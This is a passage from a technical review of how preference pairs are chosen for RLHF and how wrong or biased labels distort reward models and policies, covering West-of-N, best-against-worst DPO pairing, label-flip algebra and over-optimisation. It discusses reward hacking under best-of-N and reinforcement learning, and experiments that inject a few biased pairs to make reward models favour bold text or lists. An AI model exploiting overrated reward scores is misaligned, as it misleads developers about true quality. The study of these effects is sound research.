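Real data offers some evidence that small score gaps mark unreliable labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reversed the labels of the tenth of its pairs with the weakest measured preference and reports that this reduced the influence of wrong labels. In the normal model, reversing labels could never help, because even the closest pair is labeled correctly half the time. Reversal can help only when the labels and scores come from different sources and can therefore disagree, which they can't when a judge labels pairs by its own scores.

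### The tails of real judges' errors

Whether selection helps depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how fast errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens to true quality when a developer keeps only responses that score above a rising threshold, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error has a heavy tail (roughly, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential), the expected quality of the remaining responses falls back to the overall average. If the tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

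*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division for best-of-N selection when quality is limited to a fixed range. With normal errors, the selected response approaches the best possible quality as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail is exponential, it levels off below that. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to average quality. According to the paper, this happens because best-of-N depends almost entirely on the top of the score range. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1 per cent of scores, so a scoring defect there can decide the result while barely affecting average accuracy.

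Normally distributed errors are safe only if they are about equally large for good and bad responses. Gui and colleagues also simulated normal errors that were larger for bad responses. The highest scores then went mostly to bad responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, and choosing the top-scoring response could do worse than choosing at random. In one such failure, the scorer still ordered 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly. A judge that scores good answers accurately but confused ones erratically would have this weakness.

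The evidence on real scorers is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models gave approximately normally distributed scores to text from a chat model. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the authors doubt that error is independent of quality in practice. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, with the correctness of each response known. The selected responses rarely got worse as N grew, and did so only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model's selections on MATH-500 got worse after N = 4, but only when it scored the answers without the questions.

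A set of 32 responses is too small to show much about the top 1 per cent, and the paper warns against extrapolating beyond the number of responses tested. The tests also cover only the chosen response. A preference pair also needs a rejected one, and none of these studies examined whether the lowest scores are as trustworthy as the highest.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails, the top score in best-of-N can grow only about as fast as a power of log N. This rules out the most extreme failures that Kwa and colleagues describe for reinforcement learning, but the response with the top score can still be mediocre.

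### The West-of-N theorem

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument that pairing the best response with the worst produces clean labels. Here J(a, b) is the judge's probability that response a beats response b, and T(a, b) is the true probability. The paper's theorem rests on three premises.

1. The judge is never far off. For every prompt and every pair of responses, J and T differ by at most δ.
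2. A certain win exists. The policy can write some pair (a, b) for which T(a, b) = 1. The theorem doesn't list this as an assumption. It enters in the last line of the proof, where the paper sets the largest possible value of T to 1.
3. N goes to infinity. The pair that the judge rates highest in the sample then gets at least as high a J as any pair the policy could write.

The proof uses the first premise twice, once to go from T to J for the selected pair and once to go back from J to T for the certain win:

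T(best, worst) ≥ J(best, worst) − δ ≥ J(a, b) − δ ≥ T(a, b) − 2δ = 1 − 2δ

With δ at 0.05, at least 90 per cent of the labels are correct. If the clearest contrast the policy can produce on a prompt has a true probability of only 0.8, the guarantee for that prompt drops to 70 per cent. If the policy always answers a prompt equally well, there is no useful guarantee for that prompt.

The first premise is the hardest to satisfy because it limits the judge's worst error on any pair, whereas developers usually measure average accuracy. The judge with rare large errors is right on 98 per cent of random pairs, but it is nearly certain of the wrong answer on some pairs, so its δ is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Selection makes this worse, because searching for the highest J also searches for the pairs on which J most exceeds T. A large N brings the third premise closer to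 being true, but it also gives the search more chances to find a pair that violates the first.

The premise is even stricter when each pair has one definite winner. T is then always 0 or 1, so a judge that picks the wrong response even once has an error of at least 0.5 on that pair, and the guarantee falls to zero. The theorem is therefore useful only for graded preferences, where people would disagree about close pairs and the judge's probabilities follow their disagreement. Following that disagreement is a stronger form of calibration than the one defined earlier.

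Pairing the best response with the worst can still produce accurate labels without the theorem's guarantee. The theorem guarantees nothing in the normal model, because the quality order is definite and the judge sometimes gets it wrong, yet 99.9 per cent of the labels are correct at N = 64. The distribution of the judge's errors explains this result better than a worst-case bound does.

### The West-of-N experiments

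Pace and colleagues tested the method mainly on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a judge on half of a set of human comparisons. A policy then generated 64 summaries for each remaining post at a temperature of 0.7, and they used the judge in a knockout tournament to pick the best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs.

The table compares rules for making the synthetic pairs. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human comparisons. The win rate is how often the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 64 new ones beat a single ordinary summary, according to a separate model trained on human preferences.

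| Training data | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pairing the best response with the worst ranked first on both measures. Pairing responses at random slightly lowered both, which fits the paper's explanation that the judge has to label every pair, including those it can't order reliably. The judge was right 72.5 per cent of the time on its human test set, close to the 75 per cent in the normal model.

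Label error alone doesn't explain the table. In the normal model, best against random of 64 has an error rate of 9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random pairs, but here it produced the least accurate reward model and still had a better win rate than random pairs. The human test comparisons included few summaries that this policy would write, so a reward model could get better at judging the policy's own summaries while getting slightly worse on the test set. The evidence for this is weak, because each win rate comes from 1,000 posts and has a sampling error of about one point. Only the lead of best against worst is clearly larger than noise.

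Other results in the paper support the claim about cleaner labels. GPT-4's agreement with the labels rose with N, and keeping only the pairs on which the judge was most confident improved the reward model further. Pace and colleagues expected that selecting from enough samples might start to favor the judge's errors, but they saw no sign of this up to N = 64. The gains were smaller where the judge was less accurate.

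### Best against worst in DPO

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, used the same rule of pairing the best response with the worst to train policies with DPO, and got worse results as N grew. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sampled up to 200 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and scored them with an existing reward model. They then measured each policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The instruction-tuned Llama model's win rate was 45.2 per cent at N = 5, 46.9 at N = 20, 43.0 at N = 60 and 42.0 at N = 400. The base Llama model's results fluctuated without a clear gain, and both Mistral models eventually declined.

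To find out which response was responsible, Xiao and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained each of the four models on every dataset, producing 84 policies. Using the response nearest to μ − 2σ as the rejected one usually worked best. With 200 samples, pairing it with the highest-scoring response gave the instruction-tuned Llama model 48.1 per cent, compared with 43.1 per cent when the lowest-scoring response was rejected instead.

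They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples. The untrained model had a win rate of 23.8 per cent.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | not tested |

In the left column, a wide range of rejected responses works about equally well, and the two ends do much worse. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a difference of one or two points could be chance, and the column doesn't establish that μ − 2σ is better than μ − σ or even the mean. The high end does worse because a rejected response at μ + 2σ is nearly as good as the chosen one, so a model can learn little from the pair.

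It is harder to explain why results improve when the rejected response moves from the lowest score to μ − 2σ. Xiao and colleagues suggest that pairing the best response with the worst causes overfitting. These pairs had the lowest training loss of the datasets they compared, and they argue that the widening score gap saturates the loss until the policy fits outliers instead of general differences. But their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model. The argument works only if pairs with wide score gaps are also easy for the policy to separate, which the low training loss does suggest. The gain of seven points also seems large for the change in score gap. If scores were normal, the lowest of 400 would be about 3σ below the mean, so moving the rejected response to μ − 2σ would shrink the total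 gap only from 6σ to 5σ. Perhaps the lowest response is a different kind of text, such as a garbled or truncated answer, but the experiments don't test this.

Their remedy still uses the highest-scoring of all N responses as the chosen one, but the rejected one is the lowest-scoring of only five random samples. Increasing N then improves the chosen response without making the rejected one more extreme. Win rates rose for all four models as N went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama model between 100 and 200. The method also worked with a second reward model, although the gains levelled off.

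The worst of five is on average 1.2σ below the mean, not 2σ, but the table suggests that this difference hardly matters. Using the worst of five instead of the overall worst also reduces label accuracy only slightly. In the normal model with N = 64, the error rate rises from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. A developer who chose the rule by label accuracy alone would still pair the best response with the overall worst and, on this evidence, get a weaker policy.

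### Correct labels and useful pairs

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Pace and colleagues trained a reward model and Xiao and colleagues trained a policy. Training a reward model to give terrible responses low scores may help it reject them later, but a policy that almost never writes such responses gains little from learning to avoid them. The data also differed, since half of the pairs in *West-of-N* were human comparisons, which included responses closer in quality, while every pair in the best-against-worst DPO runs was extreme. Sample size alone doesn't explain the difference in results, because one study still found gains at N = 64 and the other found a decline at N = 60.

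Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, separated usefulness from label error by assuming a ranker that never makes mistakes. In their analysis, a larger N widens the score differences that a reward model learns, so small estimation errors are less likely to reverse an order. But it also narrows the range of comparisons until nearly all of them are between the very best and the very worst responses, so the model learns little about how to order two middling ones.

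Which effect matters more depends on the number of pairs. In a synthetic test, larger N gave higher accuracy when pairs were scarce, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, where an existing reward model defined the correct order, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 were as good as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, though the N = 2 set needed half as many generated responses. Smaller N never did better than larger N there, so the narrower comparisons seem to have been less harmful on real text.

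Pukdee and colleagues found that pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, and that the two rules tied when there were many. Neither rule produced any wrong labels, so the advantage of best-against-worst pairs in *West-of-N* may also come partly from wider contrasts between responses, not only from cleaner labels.

For DPO, the quality of the chosen response seems to matter as well as the correct order. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the loss does not directly train the policy towards high-quality responses that are missing from the pairs, however clear the preferences are. This agrees with the result that win rates rose with the chosen response's score when the rejected one stayed at μ − 2σ. How often each pair is compared also matters. In a small example with three responses, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator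 and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO reversed the order of two responses and lowered the average reward when some pairs were more common than others. The problem disappeared when every pair appeared ten times. Pairing only the best and worst responses makes the comparisons very uneven, because it never compares responses in the middle of the ranking with each other.

Two studies from 2026 tested related ways of choosing pairs. Han and colleagues derived a rule for choosing which pairs to label from a large pool, based on how much each comparison reduces uncertainty about the final policy. It consistently beat common selection rules for the same number of labels. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues studied DPO with new responses at every step. They picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then kept the pairs with the widest gap in the policy's own implied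 scores. This gave no consistent gain over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per update, although one fragile small model kept more of its general ability. The study doesn't directly test pairing the best and worst responses as ranked by a judge, because it used the policy's scores to measure the gap. Its largest policy had 7 billion parameters.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared ranking rules using the same base model, scoring model, prompts and number of pairs. A policy trained on 4,000 pairs ranked by a hard gate hit its target on 31.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 13.4 per cent for a policy trained on 4,000 pairs ranked by an unweighted sum. The paper concludes that a score that selects good responses does not necessarily produce good DPO pairs, because DPO trains only on the two responses in each pair.

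## What wrong labels do to a reward model

However a developer selects the pairs, some labels will be wrong, and the reward model will learn from them too. If the errors are random, the model can still learn which responses are better, but not how much better they are. If the labels mistakenly favor responses with a particular feature, the model learns to reward that feature.

### Random flips

Suppose response A beats response B with probability p, and a random fault then reverses each label with probability ε, whatever the two texts contain. A ends up as the chosen response if it wins and the label stands, or if it loses and the fault reverses the label. The probability that the data show A as chosen is therefore

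p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The average Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is lowest when the model's probability, σ(r(A) − r(B)), equals p̃. Therefore, with enough data, the reward model learns p̃ instead of p.

Rearranging the formula gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). If ε is below ½, p̃ and p lie on the same side of ½, so the better response still gets the higher score. At ε = ½, p̃ is ½ for every pair, so the labels don't show which response is better. If ε is above ½, the model learns the reverse order.

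Wrong labels can shrink the score difference between two responses without changing their order. If p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, A is the chosen response in 74 per cent of labels instead of 90 per cent. The log-odds, which are the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model, fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Even a response that always wins is labelled as chosen with probability 1 − ε, so no fitted difference should exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

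| True p | True score difference | Observed p̃ at ε = 0.2 | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.799 | 1.38 |

Flipped labels multiply small reward differences by about 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, and shrink large ones much more. A response that would beat a poor one 99.9 per cent of the time under correct labels gets almost the same reward as one that would beat it 99 per cent of the time.

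Flips also make each label less informative. The better response is identified by whether p̃ is above or below one half, and flips multiply its distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the flips takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This multiplier is 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. With p at 0.55, for example, putting the observed share two standard errors above one half takes about 400 clean labels, or about 1,100 labels at ε = 0.2. The multiplier is higher for clear pairs, because flips also increase the sampling error when p is far from one half. Estimating a p of 0.9 equally well at ε = 0.2 takes about six times as many labels.

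### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that the model can fit any set of probabilities, that it has enough data to do so, and that ε is the same for every pair.

A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't meet the first condition, however large its network, because its lead for A over C must equal its lead for A over B plus its lead for B over C. Suppose the true leads are 2.2 for A over B and 2.2 for B over C, so A leads C by 4.4. At ε = 0.2, the labels imply leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No three scores can match all of these, because the first two add up to 2.1. If every pair has equally many labels, the best fit has leads of 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64. The model therefore understates the two narrow leads in the labels and overstates the wide one, and its 1.64 even exceeds the supposed maximum of 1.39. Under random flips, a Bradley-Terry fit is only approximate, even if the model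 was exactly right for the clean labels.

The order is still correct in this example, as it always is with unlimited data and equally many labels for every pair. The fit then ranks responses by their share of wins, and flips pull all the shares towards one half without reordering them. When comparisons are uneven, the order can be wrong. Suppose A is 4.5 points above C and is compared only with C. B is 4 points above C but is compared only with D, which is halfway between B and C and is also compared with C. At ε = 0.2, A's fitted lead over C shrinks to 1.35. B's lead over D and D's lead over C each shrink to 0.99, which puts B about 2 points above C. The fit therefore ranks B above A, although A is better and most labels for each pair favour the better response. More labels for the same three pairs wouldn't correct this.

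The second condition is about data. Most preference pairs have only one label, so a reward model has to average over similar pairs. A large network that sees the data many times can memorise the wrong labels instead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as a tendency of reward models trained on noisy data. Training for a single pass gives the network less opportunity to memorise them.

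The third condition, a constant ε, is also unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that label noise in public datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50 per cent, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts have more noise. If ε varies between prompts but is the same whichever response is better, the reward model still learns the right order on each prompt where ε is below one half, but the reward gap shrinks as ε rises. A response that wins 90 per cent of the time gets a reward lead of 1.82 where ε is 0.05 and only 0.49 where it is 0.35. On a prompt with a wrong answer key, ε can be close to 1, and the reward model learns the wrong order there even if the average ε over the dataset is low.

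### Deterministic rankers

A deterministic judge gives the same label every time it compares the same two texts. So if some set of scores orders every training pair as labelled, the gaps between fitted scores grow until training stops, as they do with a perfect verifier's labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that two loss functions for graded labels such as "slightly better" have the same problem, and adds a penalty to keep the fit finite.

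Random flips limit this growth, because a label that contradicts the scores adds more to the loss as the scores move apart. With a perfect deterministic judge and random flips at ε = 0.2, the labels imply that the better response in every pair should score 1.39 higher than the worse one. This lead depends only on the error rate, not on how much the two responses differ in quality.

Errors that the network can predict impose no such limit. A deterministic judge that is wrong on 20 per cent of pairs also has an ε of 0.2, but if its mistakes follow a rule that the network can learn from the text, the network can fit the wrong labels as closely as the right ones. The gaps then grow without limit in favour of the response the judge ranked higher, even where that ranking is wrong.

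### Two judges with the same error rate

Two hypothetical judges illustrate the difference between random and systematic error. Each mislabels 20 per cent of pairs. All the pairs have the same gap in quality, and the better response is the longer one in half of them. The first judge errs at random. The second favours longer responses, so it labels 95 per cent of pairs correctly when the better response is longer and 65 per cent when it is shorter. A developer trains one reward model on each judge's labels, with unlimited data. Each model can raise a response's score for being better and for being longer.

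| | Random error | Liking for length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels when the better response is longer | 80% | 95% |
| Correct labels when the better response is shorter | 80% | 65% |
| Correct labels overall | 80% | 80% |
| Points for being better | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Points for being longer | 0 | 1.16 |

The points come from the log-odds that a label is correct. For the second judge, these log-odds are 2.94 when the better response is longer and 0.62 when it is shorter. The points for quality plus the points for length equal 2.94, and the points for quality minus the points for length equal 0.62.

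Both reward models order all of these pairs correctly, since 1.78 is more than 1.16, but the second model errs on other pairs. It gives the longer of two equally good responses a 76 per cent chance of being preferred. If points for quality grow in proportion to the difference in quality, it also scores a longer, worse response higher whenever that difference is less than about two thirds of the one in the training data.

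More data helps only with the first judge. With 1,000 of its pairs, the reward model could by chance learn to add or subtract up to about 0.16 points for length, and 100,000 pairs reduce that to about 0.016. With the second judge's labels, more pairs bring the points added for length closer to 1.16.

Held-out labels from the same judge can't reveal the bias. Each reward model agrees with 80 per cent of its own judge's new labels. The second model has the lower log loss, 0.42 against 0.50, because it has learned when its judge is likely to be wrong. A developer who compared the models on these two measures would choose the biased one. Human labels may not expose the bias either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length confounds human preferences too, including a positive correlation between length and preference in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons.

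*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who label under stress. In the paper's model, an annotator's preferences depend partly on their state at the time, and the reward model fits the average over all states. State effects that are independent and centred on a stable preference add random noise that averages out as the dataset grows. A persistent shift in one direction remains in the average, even if the annotators' states are independent of each other. If annotators share the shift because they work under the same conditions, measuring their agreement won't detect it. The paper proposes tests of this hypothesis but reports no experiment.

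### Errors on close pairs

Many judges, like the judge with normal errors in the previous section, make most of their mistakes on close pairs. This is an intermediate case, because the error rate varies between pairs but the mistakes don't favour any feature other than quality.

If the error rate falls with the quality gap exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, wrong labels cause no lasting distortion. The reward model learns the size of the gap from how often the labels are wrong. A judge that never made mistakes would provide less information about size, because it would label narrow and wide wins the same way. If the error rate falls along some other curve, the labels still favour the better response in each pair, but the fitted gaps are stretched or compressed.

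Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compared the two kinds of label. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to define the true scores, sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300,000 pairs. They labelled every pair twice, once by choosing the higher score and once by drawing the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6 per cent of pairs, the rate expected if every pair had a score gap of about 0.7. Uniform flips at that rate would limit every fitted difference to about 0.7, but under Bradley-Terry sampling a pair with a gap of 4 gets the wrong label only 2 per cent of the time.

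Aouad and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 pairs and used each to select from up to 8,192 new responses. With both kinds of label, the best true score that selection could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variance with deterministic labels and 95.1 per cent with random ones. For a model with 1.7 billion, the figures were 98.9 and 96.3 per cent. They suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the noise averages out. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise lowered the true score.

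Their theory supports the idea that such noise slows learning without changing what the model eventually learns. If every response in a set is compared once with every other, the true score of the response with the largest share of wins gets arbitrarily close to the best true score as the set grows, even with Bradley-Terry noise. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards and a full set of comparisons, which preference datasets rarely have.

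Both types of random error can occur together. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates annotators who compare short sequences of an agent's behaviour. It draws each label from a Bradley-Terry probability and then flips it with a fixed probability, so the flip formula applies with p taken from the Bradley-Terry model. The simulation also includes ties, discarded queries and uneven attention to different moments. Its reward models differed substantially from those trained on clean labels, but the design doesn't show how much of the difference came from flips.

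### Experiments with random errors

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF, and a set of votes from users of the LMSYS chatbot comparison site. They trained reward models from four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows each model's accuracy with 30 per cent of labels reversed, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

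| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models tolerate flipped labels well until 30 to 40 per cent of labels are wrong. Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes this tolerance look greater than it is, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy were 70 per cent, guessing would achieve 71 per cent of that peak. A model that kept 95 per cent of its peak accuracy would then keep about four fifths of its lead over guessing, but one that kept 78.9 per cent would keep only about a quarter.

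The labels also contained errors before the experiment. The paper cites an agreement rate of 73 per cent between annotators on general instructions. If all the disagreement came from independent random errors, each annotator would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Reversing 30 per cent of those labels would raise the error rate ε to about 0.36, because the factors 1 − 2ε multiply.

The rule for the number of pairs explains only some of the results. At 30 per cent flips, a dataset is equivalent to at most 16 per cent of its original pairs. In the paper, HH-RLHF needed just 10 to 25 per cent of its pairs to reach 95 per cent of full accuracy, while SafeRLHF needed at least half. The flips should therefore have affected SafeRLHF most, but HH-RLHF did worst with three of the four starting models. A larger network may memorise more of the wrong labels, which would fit the poor results of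 the 7-billion Llama 2 model. But size alone can't be the reason, because the chat version of that model is the same size and lost much less on both datasets.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, measured regret, the true reward lost by following the fitted model's choice instead of the best one. In their synthetic experiment, each "prompt" was ten random numbers, and a known formula gave the true rewards of two possible actions. They trained small networks on 16,384 comparisons, after making 10 to 80 per cent of them ambiguous by drawing their labels using a random preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of the true one. On clean test data, regret rose with the share of ambiguous comparisons and varied more between runs. The same happened with two other reward formulas, and with labels drawn using a normal curve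 instead of the Bradley-Terry one.

The random probabilities in this experiment average one half, so making a share m of comparisons ambiguous has the same average effect as flipping a share m/2 of the labels. Even the worst case, m = 0.8, corresponds to an ε of 0.4, which still preserves the true order. The higher regret is therefore best explained by a lack of data, since 16,384 comparisons at that error rate carry no more information than about 650 clean ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs, but in this setting enough additional data should also reduce the regret.

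Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of noise in graded labels. Annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset rate each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The researchers' method learns the thresholds between the grades together with the scores. They corrupted 25 to 100 per cent of the training labels, either by moving each one up or down a step with equal probability or by replacing it with any of the seven grades at random. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Its last column is a calculation of the share of clear-preference labels that random replacement reverses.

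| Labels corrupted | Moved by one step | Replaced at random | Reversed by random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

With 75 per cent of labels replaced, about a third are reversed, and the reward model keeps 86 per cent of its clean accuracy. This is within the range found in the four-dataset study, although the models and tests differ. At 100 per cent replacement, reversed and correct labels are equally common, so the model learns nothing useful. Small differences in the table mean little, because accuracy was nearly four points higher with every label moved than with three quarters moved.

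The paper calls the one-step moves "systematic shift noise" and says the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. But each move is equally likely to go up or down and doesn't depend on the responses, so this is random error as defined here. The moves also never reverse a pair, since a slight preference becomes at worst a tie. The result shows that the method tolerates small random errors in preference strength, but the experiment doesn't test a consistent bias, such as moving every label towards the longer response.

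### Experiments with systematic error

The clearest test of a consistent bias is an older one by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), *From Lists to Emojis*. For each format they tested, bold text or lists, they removed the UltraFeedback pairs that contained it and added pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture and tested them on 200 new pairs per format, whose responses also differed only in that format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher half of the time.

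| Added pairs | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Before filtering, the dataset had 71,600 pairs, so the largest addition in the table was at most about 500 pairs. The two responses in each added pair had the same content, so the labels gave no information about quality. They also didn't invert any true preference, so an audit that counted only inverted labels would have missed them. These pairs had a large effect because the responses differed only in format and the labels all favored the same one, so the model could reduce its loss on them only by rewarding that format.

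The filtering made the bias easier to inject because it left no pairs in which the rejected response had the format. Ordinary data includes such pairs, and they would counteract the bias. The experiment shows how few consistent pairs can bias a reward model when no other pairs contradict them, so 0.7 per cent isn't a general threshold for harm. Filtering also didn't guarantee neutrality, since the model trained without any added pairs still preferred bold text in 57.5 per cent of cases.

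Publicly available reward models show similar preferences even when nobody has deliberately added biased pairs to their training data. In the same test, FsfairX, a reward model trained on a mixture of public datasets, preferred the bold version in 95.5 per cent of pairs but the version with emojis in only 15 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that its biases match the formats more common among the preferred responses in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' choices with human ones on pairs that differ in a single feature, then looks for the source of each bias in the training data of widely used reward models. It concludes that standard training magnifies small artefacts in the data. Studying existing data gives weaker evidence of cause than adding biased pairs, but it covers biases that arise in practice.

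### Accuracy and the size of the scores

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Random label flips can shrink the gap between two scores from 2.20 to 1.05 without changing accuracy, and an estimation error affects accuracy only if it reverses the order. A reward model trained on noisy data can therefore stay accurate while its score differences become misleading.

Luo and colleagues make part of this argument precise. Their upper bound on regret depends on how often the best response is only slightly better than an alternative. With no assumption about this, regret is at most a constant times the cube root of the squared error in the scores. If the best response almost always wins clearly, the bound approaches a constant times the squared error. Scores with the same error can therefore lead to much better choices when the best response wins clearly. Ignoring constants,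 a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 in the first case and close to 0.001 in the second.

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, flipping more of the training labels moved the reward models' probabilities towards one half but left most of their choices the same. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 per cent of them flipped. Accuracy changed little while confidence fell, so the original model must have been overconfident on this test. The flips happened to reduce that overconfidence, but they added no information and would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident.

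The scale of the scores also complicates comparisons between reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their graded method with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, without any added noise. The graded model made 282 errors and the Bradley-Terry model made 433. In the pairs each model ranked wrongly, the wrong response led by an average of 0.50 points for the graded model and 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers interpret the smaller leads as better calibration, but dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by eight would reduce its average wrong lead to about 0.5 without changing any of its choices. A fairer comparison would measure each model's wrong leads relative to its correct ones.

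Their test of predicted grades is more convincing. They took reward models trained with three older methods for graded labels, froze the scores and fitted new thresholds to correct for differences in scale. The best of these models predicted the exact grade on 16.1 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 29.7 per cent for the model that learned scores and thresholds together. Rescaling therefore didn't make up for all the information about preference strength that the older methods had failed to learn.

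A developer who selects new pairs by the size of their score gap can select the wrong ones even with an accurate reward model. Suppose the developer keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 1. If the reward model's training labels had random flips at ε = 0.2, a fitted gap of 1 corresponds to a true gap of about 2, so the developer discards many pairs they meant to keep. At ε = 0.3, the labels imply no gap larger than 0.85, so if the model fitted them exactly, the developer would keep no pairs.

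## How the errors reach the policy

Wrong labels can reach the policy by three routes. A developer can fit a reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection to search for responses the model scores highly. They can train the policy directly on the pairs with DPO, or skip the pairs and use each verdict from the verifier or judge as a reward. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N keep scoring new responses, so they can find ones that are scored wrongly. In a single round of DPO, the policy learns only from the responses already in the pairs.

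### How search finds overrated responses

The highest-scoring responses usually score so well partly because the reward model overrates them. Best-of-N selection picks one such response. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so an overrated kind of response can become common. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising while true quality falls.

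Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, apply the model of normal errors described earlier to reward models of different accuracy. Under this model, the reward model's accuracy on random pairs, A, determines how much of a response's lead over the average score reflects real quality. On average, that share is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores. Wen and colleagues compute the relationship between this share and A numerically, but the share simplifies to cos²(πA). The last column of the table is a further calculation from the same assumptions, comparing the quality gained by selecting with this reward model to the gain from a perfect one.

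| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of a score lead that is real | Quality gained, relative to a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 60% | 10% | 31% |

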